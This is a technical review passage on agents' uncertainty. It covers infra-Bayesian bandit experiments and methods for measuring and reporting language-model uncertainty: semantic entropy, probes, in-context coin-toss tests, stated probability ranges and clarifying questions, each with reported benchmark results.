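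In one experiment, the agent chooses between two levers. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities may change arbitrarily within these ranges at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent might choose either lever, depending on its prior. But Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior also chooses the second lever, so the disadvantage comes from an unsuitable prior.

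In another experiment, one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In risky worlds, unlike safe ones, the better lever also has a small chance of giving a penalty of 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent prepares for both kinds of world without giving them probabilities. The table shows how often the penalty occurred and the median regret, which is the expected reward an agent lost by not knowing the best policy from the start.

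| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Disaster rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior, but far better than one with a badly wrong prior. It assigned no probability to danger, so a bad guess could not mislead it. In mostly safe worlds, this meant it could not benefit from a good guess, and its caution led to a regret of 39.6. That is equivalent to pulling the worse lever 99 times, since each such pull in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average.

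## Measurements of language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one, given the text so far. Its parameters are fixed after training, so the same text always produces the same predictive distribution. In Shaker and Hüllermeier's terms, it is a probabilistic agent, because training picked one hypothesis and discarded the rest.

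A language model predicts the next token, but it also defines a joint distribution over sequences, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a prompt describes an untested coin, that distribution can reflect uncertainty about the coin's bias. The model has only one rule for continuing texts and no others to compare it with, but that rule can predict coin flips as a Bayesian agent would.

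Users can also ask a model how sure it is. The model generates its reply from the same parameters as its earlier answer, and the stated confidence may not match the probabilities it assigned to that answer.

When a model is asked the same question in a hundred separate conversations, the shares of the different answers approximate the probabilities the model already assigned to them, so the repetitions only estimate one distribution. To learn more, a researcher has to put an earlier answer into the prompt, look inside the network or ask a different question.

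### Many right answers, or no knowledge

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) compares two medical questions. The question of which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack has one correct answer, insulin. The question of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes has several, including metformin and sulfonylureas. If a model spreads its probability evenly over four answers to each question, the entropy is 2 bits in both cases, even though the model's distribution is far from correct for the first question and may be exactly right for the second.

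They turn the example into a proof by measuring epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true answer distribution from the predicted one. With K possible answers, at least one has a predicted probability of 1/K or less. The divergence is zero if the true distribution matches the prediction, but at least log K (2 bits for four answers) if that answer is the only right one. The prediction is the same in both cases, so no function of it can distinguish them.

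The proof is a weaker argument against reporting a single distribution than it seems, because a second-order distribution or a credal set doesn't determine the distance to the truth either. Tomov and colleagues show this for ensembles. If each member puts all its probability on a different answer, their disagreement is at its maximum, yet the average of their distributions may exactly match the true one. The example of the two coins is a better argument for reporting more than one distribution, because there a single distribution leaves out information that the learner could have given.

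Entropy is much more useful when every question has one right answer. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four answers then assigns the right one a probability of only 1/4, so high entropy always means a large error. Low entropy does not always mean a small error, because the model may be confidently wrong, but a model that is accurate on average cannot be confidently wrong very often.

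### Semantic entropy

The basic experiments on language models date from 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones they used. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Their method has three steps:

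1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Use a language model to check which answers imply each other, and group those that do.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and calculate the entropy over the groups.

"Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into the same group, so differences in wording no longer count as uncertainty. A simpler version counts the answers in each group. If seven answers name one variant of the protein and three name the other, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits.

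Farquhar and colleagues compared ways of scoring uncertainty on 30 combinations of models and question sets. For each method, they measured the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. This probability averaged 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

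The method can group answers wrongly. For example, it counted answers that gave the full date of an event as different from those that gave only the year, and reported uncertainty where there was hardly any. It also misses errors that a model repeats every time, because it measures whether answers agree with each other, not whether they are correct. This is the main criticism in a 2026 *Position* paper, which calls such methods "just unsupervised clustering".

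Farquhar and colleagues state that they do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They chose factual questions and arithmetic problems with definite answers, where entropy rises with ignorance, so their success is not evidence against the argument about the coins.

### Putting an answer in the prompt

Training on pairs of answers works because seeing one answer helps a model predict the other only if the model doesn't already know the probabilities. Researchers have looked for the same effect in models without this training by putting an answer in the prompt.

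Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, illustrate the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with two prompts. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. They first trained a small model on artificial questions, each marked to show whether its answer was fixed or redrawn at random each time. When they put an answer in the prompt, the model raised that answer's probability for the fixed questions, even if the answer was wrong, but not for the random ones.

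For real text, they took the model's most likely next tokens and added each one to the end of a copy of the prompt. They put each copy before the original prompt, separated by a marker that signals a new document, and recorded the lowest entropy that any of the copies produced. To check the result, they used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If the larger model was nearly certain about a token, they classified the smaller model's uncertainty as epistemic, and otherwise as roughly aleatoric.

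The test separated the two classes with scores of 0.61 to 0.71 for LLaMA models, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the small model's ordinary entropy. For Pythia models, it scored 0.53 or 0.54, no better than ordinary entropy. Removing the marker between the copies lowered one LLaMA score from 0.68 to 0.56.

These failures suggest that the test is fragile because text often repeats itself. A model may copy an answer because copying usually predicts the text well, without treating the answer as evidence. A model that copied every coin toss it saw would predict heads after seeing heads, whether the coin was fair or two-headed. Training on pairs of real, independent answers corrects this because copying a random answer raises the loss. Ordinary training on text may not correct it.

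In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed a related method for questions with several right answers. Tomov and colleagues describe it as examining how well a model's answers withstand misleading information in the prompt, and object that it relies on unrealistic assumptions about how models handle such conflicting information.

### Continuing a record of tosses

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested joint predictions more directly. They gave models a record of 50 coin tosses and sampled many continuations of 25 or 100 imaginary tosses. A Bayesian agent that ignores the order of tosses satisfies the martingale condition, so on average the imaginary tosses should not shift its estimate of the coin's bias.

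Over 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would produce, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, models left that range more often. When the data were numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from Bayesian behavior in the main test, and GPT-3.5 did so under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written in ordinary language.

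Some drift over long runs is unsurprising. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of drifting at each toss, it has a 22 per cent chance of drifting at least once in 25 tosses and a 63 per cent chance in 100. Falck and colleagues allowed for this by concentrating on short runs and large departures.

They also measured how much the share of heads varied between the imaginary continuations. For a Bayesian agent, this spread should roughly halve when the number of real tosses quadruples. It shrank more slowly for GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2 model, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

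Falck and colleagues note that a model's belief about the bias can be identified from whole continuations but not from one-step predictions, which agrees with the argument about the coins. Their results add a practical difficulty, since a joint distribution that drifts does not come from a single belief that could be recovered.

### Looking inside the network

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues also trained *probes*, simple classifiers, to predict from the small model's activations alone (the numbers it computes while processing a text) whether the larger model would be certain about the next token. In the main test, the small model's entropy was always between 2 and 3 bits. The best rule based on entropy alone scored 0.54, but a probe trained on Wikipedia articles scored 0.94. Without further training, the same kind of probe scored 0.82 on computer code and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums.

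The test left out tokens for which the larger model's prediction was neither nearly certain nor about as uncertain as the small one's. In one pairing of models, including these tokens lowered the accuracy from the high 80s to about 75 per cent. The labels are also imperfect, because they class uncertainty as aleatoric when neither model has learned the relevant fact.

The activations may contain information about ignorance that the output lacks, as with credal sets built from embeddings, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this. Entropy is only one summary of the output, and Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues did not compare their probes with a classifier that sees every output probability. If a model's four most likely next tokens are different years, a reader can guess that the text requires a particular fact, whereas if they are "a", "the", "one" and "known", many continuations are probably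 fine. The experiment does show that entropy is a poor summary, and that the activations can help a person find out why a model is unsure.

### A harder test

Tomov and colleagues tested all these approaches on questions with several right answers, using open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They estimated the probability of each right answer by counting how often it appears with the relevant fact in Wikipedia. For a question whose answer is a component of the "fire triangle", they found 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, which gave probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

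The table shows how often each method correctly ranked two questions by the divergence between these probabilities and the model's. Random guessing gives 0.5. Each TriviaQA question has one right answer, while many questions in AmbigQA and MAQA have several.

| Method | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Yadkori and colleagues' prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.56–0.66 | 0.53–0.60 |
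| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.57–0.65 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

Every method did worse on the questions with several right answers. On the most ambiguous ones, many rankings were reversed, so high entropy indicated that the model was close to the truth.

The standard is debatable, though. A model that always answers "heat" is far from the Wikipedia proportions but never wrong, and most users would be happy with it. Tomov and colleagues found similar proportions in other collections of text, but acknowledge that nobody has shown that an ideal language model would match them. The low scores are good evidence that a method which detects ignorance on trivia questions may be measuring only the spread of answers, but they don't mean that these methods miss false answers.

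### Asking for a range

In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their doubt about their own probabilities. In one prompt, the model gives each possible answer a lower and an upper probability. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities, so it is zero for any single distribution. Their example is a question about which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, which England and Wales hosted jointly. A model that gives each country a range from 0.45 to 0.55 scores 0.1, and one that gives each 0.1 to 0.9 scores 0.8. Both might report 1/2 for each country if they had to give one number.

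In another prompt, Yang and colleagues ask the model to price a bet on each answer so that the prices add up to one dollar. This produces an ordinary distribution, and they use its entropy to measure ambiguity.

In one test of the prompts, GPT-5-mini had to work out a rule for scrambling words from examples. A random process also turned some letters into lower case. As this randomness increased, the entropy of the betting prices rose and the range score stayed nearly flat. When the model had more examples, the range score fell along with the model's errors. An ordinary statement of confidence did not follow the errors and stayed too uncertain.

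This is the most informative test of stated ranges so far, because Yang and colleagues controlled both the chance and the evidence. But the comparison with ordinary confidence may be unfair, because they ignored upper and lower case when they marked the answers. If a model treated case as part of the answer, low confidence would have been reasonable. Each letter had a 25 per cent chance of changing case, so even the most likely version of a five-letter word would be right only 24 per cent of the time.

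They then used each score to detect wrong answers to real questions with one right answer. The table gives the probability that a score ranks a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one, averaged over five repetitions of 200 questions. The last column uses each answer's lowest probability across five runs of the same model.

| Model and questions | Share of sampled answers | One stated probability | Stated range | Range over five runs |
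|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.765 | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.880 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.643 | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.588 | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.793 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.638 | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.747 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.648 | 0.689 | 0.730 | 0.698 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.558 | 0.669 | 0.713 | 0.598 |

A stated range was hardly better than a single stated probability for GPT-5, and better by 0.04 to 0.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This fits the results on abstention, where a learner needs little more than its probability of being wrong. Both did better than the share of sampled answers, so the models' statements about themselves contained information that five samples did not.

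The entropy of the betting prices was the best of four measures for recognising ambiguous questions, although it comes from a single distribution. The prompt included an instruction to consider other interpretations and the possibility of several right answers. A language model can therefore give different single distributions for the same question, depending on what it is asked to price, and some are more useful than others.

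Stated ranges can also be badly wrong. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) asked models to estimate quantities to the nearest order of magnitude and to give intervals that contain the answer with a stated probability. The intervals contained the answer less often than stated, and as the stated probability rose, coverage often levelled off well below it. These intervals are for quantities, not probabilities, but the result is a reason to test any stated range before relying on it.

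Ordinary words are even less exact. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent, with an average of 42. The word covers a range of probabilities, as a credal set does, but a listener can't tell whether the speaker chose it because they lacked evidence or out of habit.

### Models that can ask questions

In their 2025 *Position* paper, Michael Kirchhof, Gjergji Kasneci and Enkelejda Kasneci argue that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down in conversation. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. The model cannot reduce its uncertainty if it has to answer immediately, but if it may ask which country the user means, a single question could remove the uncertainty. Once the model stops asking, any remaining uncertainty is irreducible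 again. They conclude that the labels mostly describe which uncertainty somebody intends to reduce.

As with Young's hidden bit, defining epistemic uncertainty as missing knowledge avoids the problem, since the model doesn't know the user's country whether or not it is allowed to ask. But calling the uncertainty epistemic doesn't determine what the model should do. A model could give two answers a probability of 1/2 each because it has forgotten a fact, because the question is unclear or because both answers are right. The entropy is 1 bit in all three cases, but the model should look up the fact in the first, ask the user in the second and give both answers in the third.

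Recent experiments support separating the sources of a language model's uncertainty. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) used a second model to label the cause of uncertainty. Clarifying the question greatly reduced uncertainty labeled as ambiguity but made little difference to uncertainty labeled as missing knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that the usual uncertainty scores are too high for correct answers to questions with several right answers. The scores are too low for unclear questions, because a model often settles on one reading and answers it consistently. For some models, asking the model to state its uncertainty in words detected unclear questions better than these scores did.

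*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) therefore recommends measuring ambiguity from the possible readings of a question instead of from the answers. A model that knows only the American release date might give that date under every reading, and the agreement between its answers would hide the ambiguity. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even a combination of uncertainty scores did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and that a classifier for ambiguous questions added useful information.

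Kirchhof and colleagues want models to describe their uncertainty in words, including which answers are possible, why the uncertainty exists and what would resolve it. They accept that a number is better when the recipient is another program, which may only need to compare it with a threshold. They also warn that an explanation could repeat a list of possibilities common in the training data, even if the model gives most of them almost no probability.
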